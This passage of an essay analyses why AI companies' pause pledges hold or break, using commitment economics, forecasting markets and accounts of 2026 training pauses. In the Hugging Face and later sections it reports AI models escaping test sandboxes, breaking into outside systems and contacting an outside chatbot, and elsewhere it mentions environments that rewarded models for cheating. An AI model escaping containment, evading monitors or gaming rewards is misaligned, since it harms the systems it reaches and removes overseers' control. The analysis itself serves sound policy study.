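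The sceptics' case is less reassuring about AI than about inflation. The policymakers they have in mind set interest rates many times and don't personally profit from inflation, whereas the leaders of an AI company may face the decisive pause only once, with their own shares and their colleagues' jobs at stake. If the sceptics are right that sensible people keep promises like these, Kydland and Prescott's argument can't explain the broken ones, so either circumstances changed or the people who made them were never sincere.

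### Whether anyone expected AI companies to pause

How far these models apply to AI depends partly on what people believed when the companies made their pledges. People's memories of what they believed are unreliable evidence. After Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, some critics wrote that they had never believed it. A reader searched for an earlier public prediction by one of these critics and found none. Forecasts and bets from 2023 to 2025 are better evidence because people made them before they knew the outcome.

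The bet that concerns the pledge most directly grew out of an argument in October 2023. One of Anthropic's critics doubted that the company's security commitments could ever force it to pause, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought there was a reasonable chance that they would. The critic opened a play-money market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, on whether the commitments would lead to a pause of a month or longer. Traders put the chance at about 35 percent soon after the market opened, 21 percent by February 2025 and 11 percent by October 2025.

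At least one trader thought to ask what would happen to the bet if Anthropic dropped its commitments. The critic answered that this would count as a "No" unless the new commitments were at least roughly as strict. Another commenter feared that Anthropic would pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. That person put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5 percent.

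Traders in this market had to estimate both whether Anthropic's commitments would ever require a pause and whether the company would then keep them. A low price therefore doesn't prove that they distrusted Anthropic. The table shows how the price could be 21 percent whether traders trusted the company or not.

| Chance that the commitments require a pause | Chance that Anthropic then pauses | Market price |
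|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 26% | 21% |

The fall to 11 percent is similarly hard to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards without pausing. Traders may have concluded that the company could meet its security commitments in time.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were more pessimistic. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) concerned a pause on all training runs above a certain size, announced before 2026 and made for safety reasons. In October 2024, its 82 forecasters put the chance at 5 percent. The estimate later fell to 2.5 percent and, by November 2025, to 0.1 percent, though the last figure reflects the approaching deadline more than any loss of faith. The question also required more than the pledges did, since a company could have kept its pledge by pausing one model without announcing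 a general halt.

An earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), had a lower bar. It was posted on 30 September 2023, less than two weeks after Anthropic published its policy, and was about whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. A company had to pause only if its safeguards hadn't kept up with its models' capabilities, so this doesn't mean that any of them broke a promise.

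The most useful forecast separates the chance of a pause from the chance that a dangerous capability appears. Metaculus asked 28 forecasters how likely a pause in training over a dangerous capability would be if, before 2025, a language model passed a test of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. They put the chance at 3 percent if a model passed and 1 percent if none did. No model passed in time, so nobody could check the 3 percent estimate. The forecasters may also have thought that a company could put safeguards in place without pausing. Even so, such a low estimate suggests they had little faith in pause pledges.

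Forecasters also doubted that the companies would act together. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether they would commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. Forecasters put the probability at 10 percent at one point and at 0.5 percent by November 2025. If Anthropic's pledge was meant to persuade rivals to hold back, these forecasters did not expect it to succeed.

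However, Anthropic needed engineers to join it and governments to take its policy seriously, so their trust mattered more to the company than that of forecasters. Employees who told a critic that the policy bound the company apparently believed in it, or wanted others to. Opinions differed even inside Anthropic, where one employee wrote in 2026 that he had for some time thought a unilateral pause relatively unlikely. He also accepted that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be.

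An audience divided like this could have given Anthropic part of the reward for its pledge. Some recruits may have been certain that it would pause and others may have hardly believed it at all, with the average recruit putting the chance well above the forecasters' few percent. Models in which the audience is unsure about the promiser fit this better than the simple model, in which nobody believes any promise. But they also assume that people's beliefs are right on average, and we can't tell from a single broken pledge whether they were.

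Much of the audience may have had no view about a pause. After companies made their commitments in Seoul in May 2024, one commentator complained that people noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't, but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether companies followed them. Such people would not be making the forecasts of company behaviour that rational expectations requires, so a company could earn their trust without convincing them that it would ever pause. It could therefore gain from a pledge that a careful reader would have doubted.

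## The training pauses of summer 2026

Forecasters had thought it very unlikely that AI companies would pause training over safety before 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had stopped some of their training. OpenAI had a written rule about halting development, while Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February. Comparing the two companies gives some idea of how much difference a written rule makes.

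### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

The rule dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI could develop a model further only if the risk was "high" or below once safeguards were in place. Otherwise, it could only work to make the model safer. If it forecast that a model would become critical, it had to have those safeguards ready by then.

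OpenAI illustrated the rule with an imagined case in which its staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk back down, and an outside auditor confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified one. OpenAI called pausing a potentially necessary "last resort". The chief executive's decision was final unless the board overruled it.

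OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model is Critical in cybersecurity | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The same, except that "many hardened real-world critical systems" replaces all software |
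| What OpenAI must do | Reduce the risk to "high" or below before developing the model further | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and keep the risk sufficiently low during development |
| If a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under conditions |

The new definition made the threshold somewhat easier to reach, but the new instruction to halt applied only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI did not specify the safeguards required at the Critical level. It wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

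OpenAI's clause on rivals is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy. To adjust its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, lists the clause among the main changes, whereas Anthropic put its version in a footnote. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August or September 2026 statements about Astra, the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

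*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the clearer structure but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The main complaint was that OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

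| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work in stages |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run, and promised to revise the framework |
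| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical, and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another escape |

OpenAI had six months' warning in the imagined case of 2023, but almost none in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the statement of 7 August, describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had already crossed the Critical threshold, so it had to strengthen the model's safeguards.

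The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring. It kept the largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

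It isn't clear that the Critical rule caused this pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. But on 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause as if it were already over. If it was, it had begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. The break-in is the more likely cause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

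The framework probably had more influence on the other restrictions on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown in Astra's development. OpenAI also announced the possible danger within a day of recognising it, which would have been less likely without a published threshold to measure Astra against.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence that Astra was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards had improved. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another,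 with bait modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI had other safeguards in case they failed. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough under its framework and has since released the model.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

On a favourable reading, OpenAI did what the 2025 framework required, which was to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It finished strengthening the safeguards before it released the model. It had already judged them sufficient when it formally declared Astra Critical.

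On a less favourable reading, OpenAI reinterpreted the rule when it began to matter. Most readers would take "halt further development" to mean stopping all work on making the model more capable. But OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra in August because it judged that this work met the new requirements, which it was still writing as it applied them. It also restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical, so the finding did not stop that run.

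The wording of the 2025 rule allows either reading. OpenAI probably complied with that wording, but only because the rule let the company write the standard late and then judge whether it had met it. The 2023 rule would have been harder to satisfy because it required the safeguards to be in place by the time a model became critical, and OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening them after it found that Astra might be critical. OpenAI might have argued that Astra did not meet the old definition of critical because it could not attack all software, but the other part of that definition, about new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, was the same in both versions.

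OpenAI may also be replacing the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

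OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework yet. The closest document is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety falls short. But OpenAI did not present *Managing frontier AI risk* as a new version of the framework, so the 2025 instruction to halt still seems to apply, though newer documents describe much of what the company does in practice.

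It is also unclear who assesses these risks day to day. The 2023 framework assigned this work to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

### Anthropic's pause without a pledge

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported another incident from its own testing.

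Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks a model trains on) for several weeks. During the pause, it built a system that detects and blocks attempts by a model to escape its environment. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some risky environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

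Anthropic's pause lasted at least as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, although Anthropic no longer had a pledge to keep. This suggests that a company can pause without a binding promise, and that OpenAI might have stopped some training in August even if it had never published a framework. The comparison is rough, because the incidents differed and neither company has published how much training it stopped. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, which may have been a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic's pause.

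Anthropic had made other costly changes before the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, because its reviewers could not keep up with faults that rewarded models for cheating. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. So public embarrassment can't explain all of Anthropic's caution. But faulty environments also make a model less useful, and freezing changes to them does not halt training.

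### What the three accounts predict

Both companies accepted an immediate sacrifice, which is evidence against strong present bias, though it isn't strong evidence, because short pauses are cheap compared with the disasters they might prevent. Suppose a short pause costs only 1 and later yields 4. Even a company with a β of 0.3, far more present-biased than the government in the earlier example, would go through with it:

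0.3 × 4 − 1 = +0.2

Some of the benefit may also have come immediately. Pausing reduced the chance of another break-in that month and reassured customers and officials who had just heard about the first ones. If half of the benefit of 4 came immediately, a company that gave no weight to the future would still pause, since 2 − 1 = 1. The pauses therefore don't rule out present bias strong enough to make either company refuse a longer pause.

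Present bias may explain OpenAI's preparations better than it explains the pauses. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still defining the necessary controls when Astra arrived. A company that keeps putting off unpleasant work might end up in this position. But perhaps nobody could have written useful controls for a model with such abilities before seeing one. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need to know whether OpenAI had set internal deadlines for this work and missed them.

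Discretion alone explains the pauses well, because the danger was vivid and pausing required little sacrifice. Both companies acted after their models had broken into real systems, and both restarted most of the work within weeks. They also had commercial reasons to look careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to appear more concerned about safety, without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

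The treatment of Astra is the part of the story that fits discretion least well. OpenAI restricted work on it because of test results, not because of anything it had done outside a test. A published threshold probably helped. But the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only a month before, so OpenAI might have been just as cautious without the threshold.

The Kydland-Prescott argument predicts that a company will want to rewrite its rule when the rule begins to constrain it. The timing of OpenAI's revision seems to fit this prediction, since OpenAI announced it eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before reaching that level. This makes the revision less of a reversal, though it also means that OpenAI never promised to keep the rule unchanged once it applied.

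The changes OpenAI has announced also make its requirements stricter. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had not rated Critical. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It would be unlikely to take on that expense if it were looking for a way out of its promise.

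There is also no sign that people's reliance on the framework created the temptation to change it. OpenAI's models would have escaped, and Astra would have alarmed its testers, even if nobody outside the company had ever read the rule. Changed circumstances are therefore a better explanation of the revision so far. If OpenAI's forthcoming framework drops the instruction to halt and keeps only requirements that the company can meet without stopping, that would considerably strengthen the case for the Kydland-Prescott prediction.

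### Whether either company would accept a long pause

OpenAI's second pause suggests that the first was not just for show. On 20 September, an AI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. According to a Chinese news report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it also decided not to restart the affected training run and planned to begin a new one. Abandoning the run wasted the computing power already spent on it, a loss that OpenAI could not recover by resuming later.

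The same incident shows that a written procedure does not guarantee a prompt pause. In August, OpenAI said that if its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, the monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes and people began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that they took two and a half hours to stop the work. Perhaps OpenAI did not rate the alert as critical. It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should make small halts easier to carry out, but a person still has to order them.

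These pauses were all short, and the companies' products stayed on sale. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. The pauses probably overlapped, since both companies were holding back some training in August. A company that pauses while its closest rival has a similar problem loses less of its competitive position than one that pauses alone, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if the other kept training at full speed.

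Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed more than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection is stronger for a pause with no clear end. In 2026, engineers knew roughly what to fix. They could close gaps in the isolation of their systems, add monitoring, and then resume. Neither company had to consider a halt lasting years, which Anthropic's old pledge might have required.

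## What rules would hold under each explanation

A rule can hold a company or government to a halt lasting years only if it outweighs whatever makes them want to back out. Present bias, the Kydland-Prescott argument and changed circumstances each explain this differently, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful if another is the real cause.

### How strong a lock has to be

If the problem is present bias, it helps to agree now to a sacrifice that starts later. In the earlier example, the government votes for a pause a year ahead, then wants to repeal it when it is due to start, because the pause is worth −0.4 at that point. Repeal would gain the government only 0.4, so even a weak barrier to repeal, such as requiring a second vote after a long debate, is enough.

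The lock also has to prevent postponement, which is more tempting than repeal. A naive government values a pause next year at +1.4 and believes it would go through with it, so postponing looks 1.8 better than starting today. A law that is hard to repeal but easy to delay would therefore fail. A naive government expects to keep its word, so it shouldn't object to a lock that has no downside.

In the halt model, a rule that would hold if it started immediately can fail if its start is delayed. With an expected harm, H, of 7, the government gains 3 by permitting an unsafeguarded AI model instead of halting it, so a lock that imposes a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule would be enough. But if the rule starts in a year, the developer can spend that year building data centres that lower the value of halting from 0 to −5. The government then gains 8 by permitting the model, and the same lock is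 no longer enough.

| What the government is tempted to do | Gain that the lock has to outweigh |
|---|---|
| Repeal the pause (present bias) | 0.4 |
| Postpone the pause by a year (present bias) | 1.8 |
| Permit the unsafeguarded AI model, without data centres (halt model) | 3 |
| Permit the unsafeguarded AI model, with data centres (halt model) | 8 |

If nothing could break the lock, the delay would do no harm, because the developer would expect the halt and pay for safeguards in time. But legislators can change any ordinary law, so under the Kydland-Prescott argument the rule should bind before developers invest.

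A government could do this by controlling the investment itself, as a law against building on a flood plain does. It could refuse permission for a large data centre until the developer shows how it will protect the models it trains there. Refusing a permit wastes much less than closing a finished building, so the threat is easier to believe. The big technology companies have yet to spend much of the money they have committed, so it isn't too late for such a rule. But a data centre can train many kinds of model, and when construction starts, nobody may know which safeguards those models will need.

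A government with both problems is in a difficult position because limits on construction cause an immediate loss of money and jobs, and a present-biased government finds immediate losses hardest to accept.

If a company dropped its promise only because circumstances changed, a stronger lock would have made matters worse. In the earlier race example, the company's rivals became less likely to follow its pause, and a lock would have forced it to pause alone at an expected loss of 0.9. A promise to pause only if its rivals did would still have been worth 1.2, so the company would have had no reason to drop it.

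But a condition is useful only if it tracks the danger. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large amounts of computing power. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this seems like "really bad news" for such agreements, because dangerous models may soon need too little computing power for anyone to notice.

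Outsiders should also be able to check the condition, and the companies it binds shouldn't be able to influence it. The EU's original plan to start its high-risk rules once technical standards were ready gave companies some influence, because their own experts help write the standards.

### A cap that the regulator would choose anyway

A regulator could look for a policy that it will never want to abandon, instead of making its policy harder to abandon. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, derive such a policy in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be safe or dangerous, and it can't scale back down. A larger scale is better for society if the technology is safe and worse if it is dangerous. The company bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains, so it tends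 to scale up too fast.

People can learn whether the technology is safe by doing or by waiting. Learning by doing works because a larger scale reveals more about the technology's effects, but it risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. Learning by waiting works because some effects take time to appear, but it delays the benefits if the technology is safe.

For example, suppose a technology can run for two years, either as a trial at a scale of 1 or at a full scale of 10. Each unit of scale is worth +1 a year to society if the technology is safe and −2 if it is dangerous. The technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and by the second year even a trial shows whether it is. The company gets the whole benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm, and nobody discounts the future.

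| | Society gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale from the start | 2 | 11 |
| Trial first, then full scale only if the technology is safe | 6.5 | 7.4 |

On average, each unit is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 a year to society, so 10 units over two years are worth 2. Starting with a trial gives up most of the first year's benefit but avoids most of the second year's harm. Without regulation, the company would go straight to full scale.

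The regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows at each date. Here it would run a trial in the first year, then go to full scale if the technology turned out to be safe. So it sets the cap at 1 in the first year and raises it to 10 in the second only if the trial goes well. The company may stay below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the cap changes with the evidence.

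Their first theorem shows that society does at least as well on average under the cap as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, which is 6.5 in the example. This holds whatever private information the company has and however strongly it favours speed, even if the regulator knows neither. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might have no private information, and then the regulator can't improve on choosing the scale directly.

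The harder part of the proof is showing that society is no worse off when a company stays below the cap. The company is keener to expand than society is, so if it holds back, it must have a reason that matters even more to society, such as private evidence of danger or the prospect of learning more before it takes a step it can't reverse. Suppose the company in the example knows from the start whether the technology is safe. It then skips the trial if the technology is dangerous, which raises society's average result from 6.5 to 7.7.

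The second theorem concerns time consistency. Koh and Sanguanmoo imagine a regulator that later reconsiders its policy and treats past payments as sunk. The policy fails their test if the regulator could switch to another that would never be worse for society, whatever the company knows and wants, and would sometimes be better. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only policy that both passes this test and provides the guarantee.

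Other policies can provide the guarantee but fail the test. For example, a regulator could keep the same cap and promise to pay the company for reaching it. Later it would want to cancel the payment, because without it a company with private evidence of danger would be more willing to stop early. Companies may also try to manipulate a regulator that can't commit, by stopping or continuing in order to get a better policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to customers waiting for the seller of a long-lasting product to lower its price.

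The cap avoids Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency problem because the regulator does not use a promise about next year to influence what the company does this year. Each year, it permits the scale it would itself choose at that point. If the trial shows that the technology is dangerous, society could lose another 18 in the second year if the regulator raises the cap. If the trial shows that it is safe, society would lose 9 if the cap stayed at 1. The regulator therefore has no reason to depart from its plan in either case. If it had instead promised to keep the cap at 1 for both years, it would be tempted to break that promise as soon as the technology proved safe.

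The adaptive cap also deals with changed circumstances, since the regulator decides in advance how it will respond to evidence. The regulator in the model discounts at a constant rate, so it has no present bias for the cap to remedy.

### Why the cap would not make developers pay for safeguards

*Technology Speed Limits* is about how fast to scale up a technology whose danger is uncertain. A promised halt is instead meant to make developers invest in safeguards. In one extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research or new laws. But the chance of this depends on the date and the scale of the technology, not on how much the company spends.

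This omission matters because the government in the halt model could permit whatever it would choose when the time comes. That policy would be time-consistent, but it is the same discretion that led the developer to skip the safeguards.

Data centres raise a similar difficulty. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company can affect what the regulator wants only by scaling up the technology and through what this reveals. It can't build something, such as a data centre, that makes a strict cap more expensive for society. The model also has no rival companies or foreign governments, and the regulator can always enforce today's cap even though it can't commit to tomorrow's.

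The test in the second theorem is also fairly lenient. A policy passes if no alternative is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. A regulator confident about what a particular company knew and wanted might still prefer a different policy and abandon the cap. The result is most useful for a regulator that accepts it doesn't know these things.

A government could still use the cap to control the pace of development, alongside a separate policy that subsidises safeguards at the start or requires them before construction. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be set. They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some way from needing any such policy.

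### When a company gains from being bound

Developers can also benefit from commitment. Laufer and colleagues study a game between a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The creator invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. In the simplest version, the revenue they share rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product.

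Suppose two companies each earn 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each pays x² to add x units. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company makes 4 − 1 = 3.

Both would do better if each added 2, because the product's safety would be 4 and each would make 8 − 4 = 4. But the specialist can't credibly promise to add 2, because once the creator has added 2, the specialist makes 6 − 1 = 5 by adding only 1. The creator foresees this, so it also adds only 1. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem between two companies, since the specialist wants the creator to rely on a promise that the specialist would then break.

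A regulator can solve the problem by requiring safety of 2 from the creator and 4 from the finished product. If it enforces both standards, each company makes 4 instead of 3, so both should welcome the regulation.

A weak rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of only 1.6, when the companies already achieve 2. The creator can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 by itself. The creator's profit rises slightly to 3.2, while the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.64. Laufer and colleagues find this loss of safety in a wide range of cases.

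The result shows that a company can sincerely want to be bound, and that it may also welcome a rule that mainly binds someone else. The creator would support either policy, so you couldn't tell from its support alone whether a policy improved safety. The result doesn't show that AI developers would gain from a rule that slowed them down, because these two companies are partners, whereas the leading AI developers are rivals, and a long pause wouldn't increase their revenue the way safety does here.

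### Requests for a way to slow down

AI companies and their employees asked for ways to slow development several times in 2026. Anthropic did so in a blog post, *When AI Builds Itself*, on 4 June, four months after dropping its own pledge. According to Quartz (2026), co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

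In the part of its post that comes closest to a promise, quoted by Slashdot, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were reliable ways to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wanted to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would require agreement among several well-resourced developers in several countries.

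The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing that self-improving software would become an all-powerful, autonomous system. If the danger is small, a binding rule could do more harm than good, as it does in the halt model when H is below 3.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing it.

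The signatories wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". Signatures don't always reflect a company's position. Meta's chief scientist signed, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, criticised rival companies for being too full of "doom".

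In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let third parties verify it. They did not intend the agreement as a substitute for government action.

### From a request to a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, with lower values meaning better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

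Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed, in *Coordinated Pausing*, that every developer pause certain work when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

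Like the adaptive cap, a common limit would rise as people learned more. But the common limit needs commitment, because a company that agrees to it may still gain by crossing it while its rivals hold back. A regulator has no such reason to break the adaptive cap, which is set at the level the regulator would want anyway.

Developers may not have much time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 on this scale. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the recent rate. If developers start negotiating a limit only when a model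 is close to it, they will probably be too late.

A common limit could also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not fully use. A company that broke the limit could then progress very quickly. Suppose a company would gain 1 by breaking the limit in the first month, each further month of unused discoveries adds 1 to that gain, and the penalty for getting caught is 6. The limit stops holding in the seventh month, when the gain reaches 7, and rivals who foresee this may break it sooner.

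Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary limit gains time and developers could raise it in small steps. Gradual increases would let companies use some of their discoveries, which should reduce the temptation to abandon the limit. Larsen and colleagues would also prefer to restrict work on new algorithms.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had lower perplexity than o3 but scored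 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also warned that the limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He suggested also tracking what models can do once all their training is done, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also worries companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

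Perplexity is easy to manipulate, too. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, which would put it within any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Perplexity can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into smaller pieces than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity look lower in a direct comparison. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this by testing every company's models on the same data. Pachocki did not say who that third party would be.

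Another proposal is to limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while more goes to serving customers. Companies would log all their computing, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. False reports would carry legal penalties. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

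This approach would not stop a company from switching its computing power back to research, so it also needs a lock. But the company's data centres would stay busy and earn money during the slowdown. That would lower K in the halt model and make the rule easier for a government to enforce.

### What the requests say about their makers

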